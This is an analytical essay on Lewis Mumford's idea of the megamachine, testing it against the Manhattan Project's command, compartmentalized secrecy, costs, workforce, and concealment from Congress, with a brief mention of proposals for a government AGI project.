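# The Manhattan Project, the space programs and the military-industrial complex as modern megamachines

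## What is a megamachine, and why did Mumford think it had returned?

A megamachine is a large organization of people commanded as if they were parts of one machine. The American writer Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) coined the word in the 1960s. He used it first for the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids, and then for the institutions building nuclear weapons, missiles and space rockets in his own lifetime. These included the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, the American and Soviet space programs, and the military-industrial complex, meaning the armed services, arms contractors and legislators whose shared interests support military spending. Mumford claimed that modern states had revived a five-thousand-year-old way of organizing labor. The claim has practical interest again because some people now want a government to build artificial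 general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, in one large project.

Mumford was experimenting with amateur radio at thirteen, went to a technical high school because he meant to become an electrical engineer, and published his first articles in *Modern Electrics* in 1911, according to the author's note in his *The Myth of the Machine*. But he made his name as a critic of architecture and cities, and in *Technics and Civilization* (1934) he was fairly hopeful about where machinery was heading. Zachary Loeb, in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, connects Mumford's later pessimism with the death of his son Geddes on the Italian front in 1944 and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki a year later. By 1959 Mumford was dismissing the 1934 book as a museum piece because he had wrongly assumed in it that people were losing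 their faith in the machine. Eugene Halton, in *A Brief Biography of Lewis Mumford (1895-1990)*, quotes him in 1972 describing his major books as attempts to understand the "repeated miscarriages of mind" that had held back every historic civilization.

### From two kinds of technology to one machine

The idea starts in a short essay, *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, in which Mumford (1964) argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. The democratic kind is small in scale, relies on human skill and animal energy, and stays under the direction of the craftsman or farmer who uses it. It is weak but durable. The authoritarian kind appeared around the fourth millennium BC under the first kings, who combined astronomy, written records and forced labor to command thousands of people at once. It was immensely powerful but unstable, because its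 human parts could disobey. Mumford thought that automation had removed this weakness, and he called the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers the pyramid builders of the age.

Americans in 1964 did not feel like pyramid laborers, and they elected their government, so Mumford had to explain why they would accept a megamachine. He argued that a "magnificent bribe" of material rewards won their acceptance of a system they did not control. Everyone could claim food, housing, transport, medical care, education and entertainment in quantities that only a small minority had ever enjoyed. In return, people had to ask for nothing that the system did not provide, and take what it did provide in the amounts that suited the system. Mumford granted that the goods were real and that sharing them widely followed a democratic principle, and he thought this was why the bargain worked so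 well. He insisted that he was giving a warning, not a prediction.

Two years later, in *The First Megamachine* (1966), Mumford named the authoritarian sort and described its ancient form. The king issues a command, claims divine authority for it and punishes disobedience with mutilation or death. A priesthood supplies the astronomy and the calendar, and keeps this knowledge secret because people who could check the ruler's errors would not believe him infallible. A bureaucracy passes orders down unaltered and collects taxes. An army enforces obedience, and a labor force does the work. For the Great Pyramid, the state drafted a hundred thousand people from the farms by the quarter, and by Mumford's reckoning they delivered roughly 10,000 horsepower. Using sledges, ramps and levers, but no wheels or pulleys, they built the pyramid 755 feet along each side, to a tolerance of about eight inches.

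Mumford meant the word "machine" literally. The engineer Franz Reuleaux had defined a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with its own function, working under human control to transmit motion and perform work, and Mumford argued that the labor gangs met this definition. This is the weakest step in the article. His claim that the workers were slavishly obedient and had no impulses of their own rests mostly on the precision of what they built. Yet he also reports that crews painted names such as "Vigorous Gang" on the blocks, which looks more like team pride than the behavior of interchangeable parts.

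*The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)* (Mumford, 1967) describes the ancient megamachine as fragile. It "went dead" once royal power failed, as a routed army does when the chain of command breaks. Force alone could not hold it together, so it also needed the awed consent of the whole community. According to Mumford, people gave this consent because they believed that the machine was irresistible and that it benefited those who did not oppose it. This belief is the "myth" of the title, and he thought it was the ancient megamachine's one lasting contribution.

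### The machine reassembled

Mumford (1970) turned to the modern megamachine in the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, subtitled *The Pentagon of Power*. He argued that all its components had existed in the ancient megamachine "in fact or in dream", and that modern technology had made the dreamed-of ones real. The components returned one at a time. Absolute monarchs centralized power, and the impersonal state took over their claims and enlarged them. Conscription brought back forced service. The dictatorships of the twentieth century then openly combined these components, with Stalin's terror and the uniformed labor army that the Nazis used to end unemployment.

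Mumford matched the parts of the American megamachine to the ancient roles. The wartime president was the king, and a secret enclave of scientists was the priesthood. An enlarged bureaucracy, military and industrial establishment grew around them. In his account, war brought these parts together and the standing threat of another war kept them together. He called that threat the surest way of holding together components that were otherwise autonomous or nearly so. This is the most useful causal claim in the book because it can be tested. If it is true, the parts should begin to act independently when the threat recedes.

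Mumford thought that they had not had the chance. Within a decade of the first atomic explosion, he wrote, the machine's control reached beyond airfields, rocket sites, bomb factories and universities into a hundred related areas of the American economy. As evidence, he said that twenty years of the atomic energy program had cost thirty-five billion dollars, more than all American military spending on the Second World War. That comparison is wrong. The usual estimate for the war is about $300 billion in the dollars of the time, more than eight times his figure for the atomic program. In his next sentence, he put the cost of the Cold War at over fifty billion dollars a year. By his figures, the atomic program averaged $1.75 billion a year, at most three and a half percent of that. The error does not affect his argument about secrecy and command, but it does remove one support for the idea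 that atomic work by itself had come to dominate the economy; if anything had, it was military spending as a whole.

Ancient kings relied on punishment, but Mumford conceded that the modern system needed it less because it substituted "rewards, or seeming rewards". By 1970 he had renamed the magnificent bribe the megatechnic bribe and described the penalty for refusing it. In Loeb's summary, those who go along share in the pleasures of an affluent society, while anyone who tries to live independently of the system looks like a saboteur.

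Mumford called the system's products new pyramids. He included nuclear reactors and weapons, space rockets, underground control centers, fallout shelters (which he considered tombs), skyscrapers and superhighways. He argued that they served to validate the power that built them, as the pharaoh's tomb validated his claim to be a god. The list is too broad, because people drive on superhighways every day and would want most of them whatever they thought of the government. The comparison has some force when builders want an object mainly for what it displays, but size alone does little to support it.

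Mumford changed his answer about who commands the megamachine. In 1964 he held that even in dictatorships the center of authority no longer lay in a visible person but in "the system itself". In his 1970 book the wartime president is king, but later passages quoted by Loeb identify the "ultimate 'decision-maker' and Divine King" as "the Central Computer", an eye from which no secret or disobedience could hide. If the commander can be a president, a computer or nobody in particular, the theory can be made to fit any system, though the three answers could also be read as stages in which a person gives way to an organization and then to a machine. Mumford was also more sober about computers than those passages suggest. He thought their powers overrated, pointed to the computer trouble during the Apollo 11 landing, wanted people to keep the right of final decision, and wrote that a society under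 computer control was possible but "not determined".

The title of Mumford's *The Pentagon of Power* plays on the headquarters of the American military, but it also refers to five elements of power. The New York Review of Books, reviewing the book in November 1970, listed them as power (by which he meant both scientific technology and political organization), property, productivity, profit and publicity. Technology and political organization produce property and productivity, which bring in profit. Publicity makes the generals, officials and scientists at the top seem larger than human, so that others obey them more readily. This describes a coalition well, but it is less clear that it describes a machine. Property owners and profit-makers have their own interests and can hold out for better terms, whereas the pharaoh in Mumford's account did not have to negotiate with contractors.

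### Six features, and what would count against them

Mumford never reduced his account to a checklist. The six features in the table summarize his texts but are not in his own wording. They state each of his claims in a way that a historian could show to be false.

| Feature | Mumford's claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Central command | Orders start at one point and pass down unaltered | Agencies, firms or legislators rewrite or block the plan, and the leader has to bargain with them |
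| Closed knowledge | A small group holds the essential knowledge and keeps it from workers and public | Workers know what they are making; outsiders can check the experts and publish their errors |
| Replaceable human parts | Each person does a narrow task that any trained substitute could do | Work stalls when particular people leave; subordinates change the design |
| Mass mobilization | The state draws in labor and money on a scale beyond small groups, by force or by reward | The enterprise stays small, or uses people and firms that would have done the same work without it |
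| A product valued beyond its use | The thing built serves to prove the power of its builders | Leaders drop a spectacular design for a dull one that does the job as well |
| Growth beyond the original purpose | Expansion becomes an end in itself | Budget and staff shrink once the organization has met its goal, or once the goal has lapsed |

Central command and mass mobilization are common in wartime, so their presence in a country at war is weak evidence for Mumford's theory. Closed knowledge and growth beyond the original purpose are more distinctive. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of the 1970 volume, treated such growth as the center of the theory, describing a system that exalts power "strictly as the means to more power". The political theorist Langdon Winner later developed his own theory based on a similar idea.

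Mumford's best anecdote about people as replaceable parts counts against his argument. His 1964 essay ends with the astronaut John Glenn, who saved his own life by taking over when his automatic controls malfunctioned in orbit. Mumford quotes Glenn's words afterwards, "Now let man take over!", as the first protest against authoritarian technology from one of its willing agents. But the program had given Glenn the means to override the automatic system, so it had evidently left some room for his judgment and not reduced him to a component.

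Mumford's idea of the bribe could make his theory impossible to test, because he can explain miserable workers as coerced and contented ones as bribed. He offers no way to tell a bribe from a good job. A usable test would have to look at something other than contentment, such as whether workers knew what they were helping to make when they accepted the terms, and whether they could refuse, or leave later, without losing more than the job. If both were true, they made an ordinary bargain, however large the organization that employed them. Workers who did not know what they were helping to make were much closer to the position Mumford describes, even if they were well paid.

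### What the critics said

In *Partisan Review* in 1968, two years before Mumford's second volume appeared, the socialist writer Michael Harrington complained that the megamachine theory "either asserts too little or too much". If Mumford meant only that the division of labor and hierarchy have shaped history, every economic historian already knew it, and he had no need to announce the discovery of an unnamed machine. If he meant that the technology of the pharaohs and that of Lyndon Johnson were the same because both required complex organization, he had overgeneralized. Harrington drew on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who had argued in *The New Industrial State* that rocket-building gave the government an excuse to subsidize a revolutionary technology. Pyramid-building served no such purpose, and Harrington thought this difference mattered far more than any likeness.

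Treating the features as a set is a decent answer to the charge that the concept of a megamachine conveys too little. A car factory divides labor and has a steep hierarchy, but its workers know that they are making cars, and its customers want the cars for driving. Many large organizations would fail most of the six tests, so it would be informative to learn that one passes them all.

The charge that Mumford claims too much is harder to answer. He can reply that he compared forms of organization and noted the differences himself, above all that reward had replaced punishment. Galbraith's point also partly supports him. In 1966 Mumford had borrowed John Maynard Keynes's remark about pyramid-building as a way to absorb surplus labor, and had called rocket-building the modern equivalent, a case of simulated productivity. On both readings, the rocket's official purpose is not the whole reason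 for building it. The readings differ over what the money buys, and here Harrington has the stronger argument. A subsidy that leaves behind new materials and electronics is different from one that leaves behind a tomb, even if the two payrolls look alike. Still, Harrington shared many of Mumford's conclusions, including the view that the way people organize technique can express antihuman values no matter who owns the factory.

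The reviewer for the New York Review of Books found the book welcome and full of insight, but objected that Mumford blamed the narrowness of science and the pride of scientists for what were really social and political choices. The reviewer argued that controlling the size and direction of technology is a political decision, like supporting farm prices, and that scientists as a group can do little about it. Mumford had also, in the reviewer's view, played down what the technology had achieved, since the preindustrial world had never abolished famine or early death on any large scale. The reviewer's other objection was that Mumford offered no way out beyond a change of heart, after which the gates of the "technocratic prison" would open by themselves.

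Mumford had already partly replied in a 1964 essay, where he wrote that the danger did not come from any particular discovery and declined to belittle the products. He asked for technology with room for human intervention at every stage, which gives a direction, though a vague one. But the same essay traces the trouble to the methods of Bacon and Galileo, so the reviewer had not invented the complaint about science. The review's political point is also the more useful guide to actual programs. If governments choose the size of these programs, the evidence for a megamachine should be in the record of how they chose: who asked for the money, who could have refused it, and what happened when somebody did.

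Another criticism is that Mumford treats dictatorships and democracies as one kind of thing. He pairs the khans of the Kremlin with the khans of the Pentagon in 1966 and the priests of both in 1970. In the 1967 volume, he claims that constitutional government has only made the ruler's power more absolute, because the system does not recognize dissent. Yet by his own account Stalin enslaved the entire working population and suppressed free travel, free association and free access to knowledge, and Mumford describes nothing comparable in the United States. His own career also supports the criticism. Loeb notes that the Book-of-the-Month Club made *The Pentagon of Power* a main selection and that *The New Yorker* serialized much of its argument about the megamachine. A Soviet author who described the Kremlin's planners as a priesthood of human sacrifice could not have expected the same treatment.

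The word "megamachine" is easiest to defend when it is applied to programs rather than whole countries. A democracy can contain an organization that runs on secret orders and secret money, and its citizens cannot vote on a project they have never heard of. Aftergood (2010), in *Bomb Power and the Roots of Government Secrecy*, reports a similar argument by the historian Garry Wills, who held that the Manhattan Project, with its secret work and its secret funding at the president's behest, became the model for later covert activities and presidential authority. Aftergood called Wills's book provocative and its thesis not always clear or consistent, and Wills does attribute a great deal to a single cause. Even without that larger thesis, elections and a free press restrain a program only as far as legislators and reporters know about it. An American weapons laboratory could therefore, in principle,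 have resembled a Soviet one in its secrecy while differing completely in what happened to a scientist who resigned.

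## How did the Manhattan Project organize its people and its secrets?

The Manhattan Project lasted from 1942 to 1946. The Army ran it, university scientists did the research, and private companies built and operated the factories. Congress funded it under general Army headings, and most members did not know what the money was for. A textbook chapter, *Science and War*, calls the project the first really large research program to integrate science, industry and the military. If Mumford was right about the project, it should clearly show central command, closed knowledge and replaceable human parts.

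### How the project got a commander

The project began gradually, without a single founding order. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that he believed the German government was supporting the research. Roosevelt set up a committee, and the government provided its first funding, $6,000, in February 1940. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a short official history from the Department of Energy, shows impatient scientists pressing the government to move faster over the next two years. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, who headed the Carnegie Institution, got Roosevelt's approval for a national research committee in less than ten minutes. He then waited a year for evidence that a bomb was practical in wartime. A British committee code-named MAUD provided it in July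 1941, estimating that ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

Bush took the British findings to the White House in October. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to come back before producing anything. An American review confirmed the main conclusions in November, and Roosevelt returned the report in January 1942 with a handwritten "OK" and advice that Bush keep it in his own safe. On December 28 of that year, he approved full-scale plants and $500 million. Gosling judges that no single decision created the project, because each commitment led to the next. This fits badly with Mumford's picture of a king whose commands are passed down by a bureaucracy. Roosevelt's advisers wrote the proposals and brought them to him, though only he could approve them.

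By the summer of 1942 the project needed builders more than physicists, so Bush handed construction to the Army Corps of Engineers. On August 13 the Corps set up the Manhattan Engineer District, named after the borough that housed its first offices. The district's first chief was cautious and put off buying a Tennessee site that the scientists wanted at once. In September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer whose earlier work included building the Pentagon. Within two days he had acted to get the site and secured a higher priority for scarce materials.

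From then on, the chain of command was fairly clear. Under Roosevelt, a Top Policy Group of the vice president, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush, and Harvard president James Conant settled broad questions. A Military Policy Committee, with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's research office, oversaw Groves, who ran everything else. The laboratories had their own chiefs: Arthur Compton in Chicago, Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, Harold Urey at Columbia, and J. Robert Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists would design the bomb. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, while Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide operated the two largest plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

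This is close to central command, but Groves depended on other people to tell him what was feasible, and some of them resisted him. When he tried to recruit DuPont in the fall of 1942, its managers objected that nobody knew whether a chain reaction would work and that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. Groves then put three DuPont men on a four-man committee to review the whole program. They recommended only a small version of Lawrence's plant, Conant disagreed, and the two sides compromised in December. Goldberg (1995) observes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves understood the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical components. He probably thought of the companies in the same way. Seeing people as components sounds very much like Mumford's megamachine, though these people could argue with Groves and sometimes changed the plan.

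### Why the project built several factories at once

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when a neutron hits them, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further atoms. One form of uranium, uranium-235, will do this fast enough to explode, but it makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about one percent heavier, so chemists cannot separate the two and engineers have to use the weight difference. The alternative is plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor (then called a pile). Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it from the uranium.

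In early 1942 four methods of making fissile material were under consideration. Gaseous diffusion would pump a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter atoms pass through slightly more easily. The electromagnetic method would use a magnet to bend a stream of charged atoms, with the lighter ones bending more, but a single 1940-type instrument would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. A centrifuge would spin the gas so that the heavier atoms moved outward. The pile would make plutonium. In May, when money was plentiful but time was short, the scientific leaders recommended pushing all four toward full production because they could not tell which was best and were unwilling to drop any.

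Pursuing several methods at once is a form of insurance. Suppose each of three methods has an even chance of working in time, and their difficulties are unrelated. A country that builds one has a 50 percent chance of getting a bomb in time, while a country that builds all three has an 87.5 percent chance but pays up to three times as much. People who think Germany is ahead see the extra spending as prudent, though it would look wasteful in peacetime.

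In November 1942 Groves's superiors cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration, and sent the other three methods straight to full scale without the usual pilot plants. On December 1, Groves told DuPont to start design and construction, a day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Engineers had to freeze designs based on unfinished research, which later led to shutdowns and prolonged troubleshooting. The project also built heavy-water plants in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, but graphite worked, and the project never used the heavy water on a large scale.

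Los Alamos built the bombs from uranium enriched at Oak Ridge and plutonium made at Hanford. Oak Ridge had a thermal diffusion plant, the K-25 gaseous diffusion plant and the Y-12 electromagnetic plant, which by 1945 were feeding uranium to one another. The uranium went into a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece into another, and the Army Air Forces dropped it on Hiroshima. Hanford's plutonium would have started reacting too early in a gun, so the laboratory surrounded it with explosives that squeezed it from all sides. Los Alamos tested this design in New Mexico in July 1945, and the Air Forces dropped the second plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

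### How big it was

Most of the money went to the factories. The breakdown below comes from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* (Brookings) and *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) both use this history.

| Site or item | What it was for | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
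| Hanford | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Uranium, graphite, fluorine and others | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Designing and assembling the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | University and industrial laboratories | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | Insurance against the failure of graphite | $27 million | 1% |
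| Total | | $1,890 million | 100% |

Nearly three quarters of the project's total spending went on industrial plant rather than day-to-day operations. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer made much the same point to Congress in 1945, when he deplored the tendency of scientists, himself included, to pretend they had done the job with their own hands.

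The project's heaviest year was 1944, when it spent $939.4 million, according to monthly figures from Hewlett and Anderson. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), in *Gross Domestic Product*, puts American output that year at $224.4 billion, so the bomb took about 0.42 percent of it. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, also arrives at 0.4 percent, and adds that this was one percent of federal spending. (It gives 1946 as the peak year, which must be a mistake, since spending in 1946 was less than a third of the 1944 figure.)

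The 0.42 percent was an extraordinary sum for a weapon that nobody knew would work, and the final bill of $2.2 billion was about fifteen times an early estimate of $148 million. But the B-29 bomber cost about $3 billion, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, and the bomb came to less than one percent of the cost of the war. The project was a mass mobilization by any ordinary standard, but it did not reorganize the national economy.

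In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to estimate that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, roughly one American in 250. Historians usually quote the report's peak figure of 125,310 workers in June 1944, which leaves out everyone who had already left or had not yet arrived. By the end of 1946 the contractors had made about 610,000 hires. Wellerstein's estimate assumes a replacement rate of 17 percent a month and may count workers twice if they quit and came back, so it is better read as "about half a million".

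Turnover explains the gap between the two numbers. Hanford's construction force turned over at 20 percent a month, so the site replaced the equivalent of its whole crew every five months. Three workers resigned for every one the contractors fired. About a quarter of those who resigned left because of their own illness, 13 percent blamed working conditions, and 2 percent complained about wages. At Oak Ridge, monthly turnover was 17 percent among construction workers and 6.6 percent among the people who operated the plants.

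Mumford's third feature describes these workers well. Hundreds of thousands of them came and went, and the plants still opened. Unlike the pharaoh's conscripts, they could resign, but most did not know what they were helping to make, so they met only one of the two conditions proposed earlier for telling a bargain from a bribe.

The project treated its top scientists differently. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-supported causes, and his wife and brother had been party members. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party, and listed replacing him as one option. Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "without delay", whatever the files contained, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". This exception does not fit the idea of a machine with replaceable parts. It also reflects Groves's view that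 every security decision had to give way to finishing the bomb quickly.

### Need to know

Compartmentalization is the rule that each worker learns only what the job requires. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* traces it to the civilian research committee of 1940, which had adopted the armed services' security rules. The Army then extended it from the laboratories to nearly everything else. District regulations put employees into small teams and forbade them to inspect or discuss one another's work. Officials broke up factory blueprints so that no person could see the whole plant. They had suppliers make an item in one place and assemble it in another, and told plant managers to divide orders for raw materials among several firms so that nobody could guess the purpose from the quantities.

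Workers wore colored badges that marked their level of access. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*, construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue, while leading scientists wore white and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. The foundation's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* reports that when Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked in his job interview what he would be doing, he was told "Secret! Secret, secret, secret!" Many workers learned what they had made from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima.

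Officials sometimes misled workers as well as keeping information from them. The operators of the electromagnetic separators at Oak Ridge, many of them young women just out of high school, sat at panels and separated uranium-235 by keeping the readings on their dials within set limits. Officials gave employees at this plant a plausible but false account of the process and its product, and warned them that they were hearing even this only to help them do their jobs. This is the best evidence for Mumford's argument in the whole project, because these people did precise work on its central task with a false idea of what the task was.

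Los Alamos restricted information less than the project's other sites. Most of its scientists wanted a full exchange, Groves wanted the same divisions as everywhere else, and Oppenheimer set out a middle course in a memo that appears in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*. The laboratory held a regular colloquium where scientists with white badges could hear about one another's problems, including problems far from their own. Groves disliked the colloquium but tolerated it. He was stricter about exchanges between sites. In June 1943 he agreed with Compton and Oppenheimer that Chicago and Los Alamos would exchange only data that benefited both, through named individuals, and nothing on production piles, weapons or schedules. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to visit Chicago in person.

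Groves wrote afterwards that compartmentalization was "the very heart of security" and that it also improved efficiency, because it made people "stick to their knitting". In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described people working better once they knew more. He took charge of a group of young soldiers who ran bomb calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and Oppenheimer got permission for him to tell them. Feynman recalled that they had finished three problems in the previous nine months and then finished nine problems in the next three months, working nights and inventing better procedures.

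That figure is one man's memory, and part of the gain came from running several problems through the machines at once, which a new manager might have introduced anyway. Still, the story is believable and doesn't contradict what happened at Oak Ridge. Knowing the purpose of the work helps someone who could redesign the procedure far more than someone who only has to keep a needle in place. The rule of withholding that purpose suited the dial operators but worked poorly in the computing room, and the District applied it to both until somebody asked for an exception.

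The scientists' complaints were about this second kind of work. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after about a month, saying that the policy amounted to doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Szilard told Congress after the war that the bomb could have come eighteen months earlier, because compartmentalization had kept people from realizing that they could produce enough uranium-235. Szilard loathed the policy, and his claim can't be tested. But the mechanism he describes is plausible, since factories were the slow part of the project and the decision to build them had to wait until people realized this. James Franck, another physicist, was calmer in September 1945. He accepted that the Army had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said that the country had paid a "stiff price" for it in wasted talent and lost time.

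### Hiding the money from Congress

Groves applied the need-to-know rule to members of Congress as well, and rank alone entitled nobody to information. This worked while the money came from funds that Congress had already set aside for the Army's engineers. But by early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year, and Roosevelt agreed to tell a few congressional leaders about it.

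On February 18 Stimson, Bush and George Marshall met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders of the House. Stimson described the project's history and cost, and Bush described the weapon's likely power. The three legislators promised to steer the money through committee without revealing its purpose. Four senators heard the same briefing in June and made the same promise, bringing the number of informed legislators to seven out of 531. Groves and other writers cited by the Congressional Research Service have described the leadership as giving a "blank check" while "completely in the dark". The second phrase overstates their ignorance, given what Bush told them, but they had no way to check what they heard.

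Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that looked for waste in war production, and in June 1943 he telephoned Stimson about the enormous plant being built in Washington State. Stimson replied that it was part of a secret project that he knew about personally, and Truman dropped the inquiry. Late that year a *Washington Post* columnist wrote that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project there, and the Office of Censorship got the item withdrawn. Truman still heard almost nothing about the project after he became vice president. *Making (Common) Sense of the Bomb in the First Nuclear War* (Farrell, 1995) recounts that Stimson gave him his first full briefing thirteen days after Roosevelt's death made him president.

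The War Department talked Representative Albert Engel of Michigan out of visiting Oak Ridge in 1943. In February 1945 he said that he had heard rumors of extravagance and would not approve the next year's funding without more information. Stimson enlisted another member of the Appropriations Committee, and together they persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor, in exchange for a chance to see some of the project's outlying installations. Stimson and Groves went to Oak Ridge in April to prepare, in Stimson's words, "for future trouble with Congressmen". In May Engel and four colleagues spent two days there under Groves's guidance and went home satisfied.

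The reviewers' criticism of Mumford gives us reason to look for people who could have refused, but the record shows few of them. Truman gave up his authority to investigate on Stimson's word, and Engel traded his vote for a tour. Most other members of Congress accepted their leaders' assurance that the work was secret and necessary. They were already used to wartime secrecy, so their acceptance shouldn't be attributed only to the special power of the bomb. Bargaining should distinguish an American program from a pharaoh's, but very few people knew enough about this one to bargain.

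### Whom did the secrecy keep out?

Soviet agents learned more about the project than Congress did. By February 1943, a year before Rayburn's briefing, American counterintelligence knew that they were getting information from Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley. A Soviet engineer had contacts inside the Chicago laboratory by early 1944 and passed on considerable technical data before the FBI noticed him. At Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British mission, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, gave away information about the bomb itself. The project's security officers learned of these leaks only after the war.

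The Manhattan District had eleven branch intelligence offices, disguised its agents as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers, and checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for leaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* takes its count of leak investigations from a declassified volume of the District's history. Most of the leaks investigators traced came from carelessness or ignorance.

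Fuchs's spying shows the limit of need-to-know rules. They protect secrets from people at the edge of a project, but the spies who matter are likely to be near its center. Fuchs worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb, so he needed to know what the Soviets most wanted. Stricter compartmentalization would have limited what he learned about the rest of the laboratory, and that is a fair point against Oppenheimer's colloquium, but he would still have had the information his own work required.

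Security officers found no German espionage and no proven enemy sabotage. When the first large magnets at Oak Ridge failed, engineers took one apart and found dirt left in by the manufacturer. This record suggests that secrecy worked against the Axis, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Germany was little nearer to a bomb in 1945 than when the war began, and a government that has put little into its own program has less reason to spy on someone else's. Secrecy did preserve surprise against Japan.

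Secrecy also had a benefit that nobody had listed among its aims. Gosling calls it "a blessing in disguise", because Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics and could count on the money as long as the White House backed him. This probably saved time, since a public debate in 1943 over three unproven factories, two of which might turn out to be unnecessary, would have been reasonable but long. Overall, secrecy helped the builders but hindered their research somewhat, and it was most effective at keeping information from the people who were supposed to oversee them, while the main foreign rival remained well informed.

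### What became law, and what Wills made of it

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the project's operations on January 1, 1947, according to the National Park Service. The act also made wartime secrecy permanent law. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Government information usually becomes secret when an official classifies it, but on the usual reading of the act, restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had thought of it.

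But the act reversed the wartime policy of secrecy toward Congress. It set up a joint committee of the House and Senate and required the commission to keep that committee "fully and currently informed". Seven legislators had known about the bomb in 1944 because Roosevelt allowed it, but after 1946 the committee had a legal right to know. Mumford's image of a closed priesthood doesn't distinguish between secrecy from the public, which increased, and secrecy from Congress, which decreased.

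Secrecy also affected how people remembered the project. Wellerstein notes that the government's official account emphasized physics, because physicists everywhere already knew most of it, and left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Readers therefore learned about brilliant scientists but much less about the factories, which had taken more than four fifths of the money. This may be one reason Mumford's priesthood of scientists seemed to dominate the project.

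In *Bomb Power* (2010), Garry Wills argued that the project became the model for later presidential power. He traced that power more to the way the project worked than to the weapon, though he also wrote that "at the bottom of it all has been the Bomb." Aftergood called the thesis unclear in his review for the Federation of American Scientists, by which he meant that Wills never settles what kind of claim it is. Wills sometimes treats the project as a model that later presidents copied and sometimes as the origin of their powers, and at other times he equates the bomb itself with executive power. The difference matters for reform. If the project was only a model, governments can choose another one, but if the bomb is bound up with the whole machinery of the state, reform may have to wait until the bomb is abolished.

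Aftergood also found factual errors. Wills writes that the National Security Act of 1947 defined covert action and required reports to congressional intelligence committees, but the definition he quotes dates from 1991, and the law did not require such reports until 1974. Aftergood objected most sharply to Wills's fatalism about secrecy. A month earlier, President Obama had ordered that no information could stay classified indefinitely and had directed officials to open a backlog of 400 million pages within four years. Aftergood conceded that the order might fail, but he thought Wills had not shown that failure was inevitable.

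The Manhattan Project influenced how the government kept later secrets. The Federation's account of the leaks says the project established, in several respects, the template for later secret programs, and the National Counterintelligence Center writes that some of the District's innovations became standard features of government security. The stronger claim, that the project gave the president new powers to spend and act in secret, is hard to reconcile with the sequence of events. Roosevelt could spend the money because Congress had already passed the War Powers Act of 1941, and the War Department could turn Truman away because senators had grown used to trusting it in wartime. The war had given the president most of these powers before the bomb project produced any results, and the project shows how far he could use them when almost nobody knew enough to object.

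## Why did the bomb project not stop when Germany was beaten?

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945, without one. The plants kept running, Los Alamos tested a bomb ten weeks later, and in August the Army Air Forces dropped two more on Japan, which nobody in Washington thought was close to having a bomb. The people who ran the project may have had a purpose other than beating Germany to the bomb all along. If so, the project is a weaker example than it first appears of growth beyond the original purpose, one of the more distinctive features of Mumford's megamachine.

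### How the fear of a German bomb faded

In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence to support this and was assuming that German physicists were just as capable. The assumption had some basis, since German research on uranium had begun two years before the American work, as HistoryNet notes, and the Germans had quickly repaired a Norwegian heavy-water plant after Allied attacks. But in 1942 the German authorities decided that a bomb would take an immense effort they could not spare, and they kept their program small.

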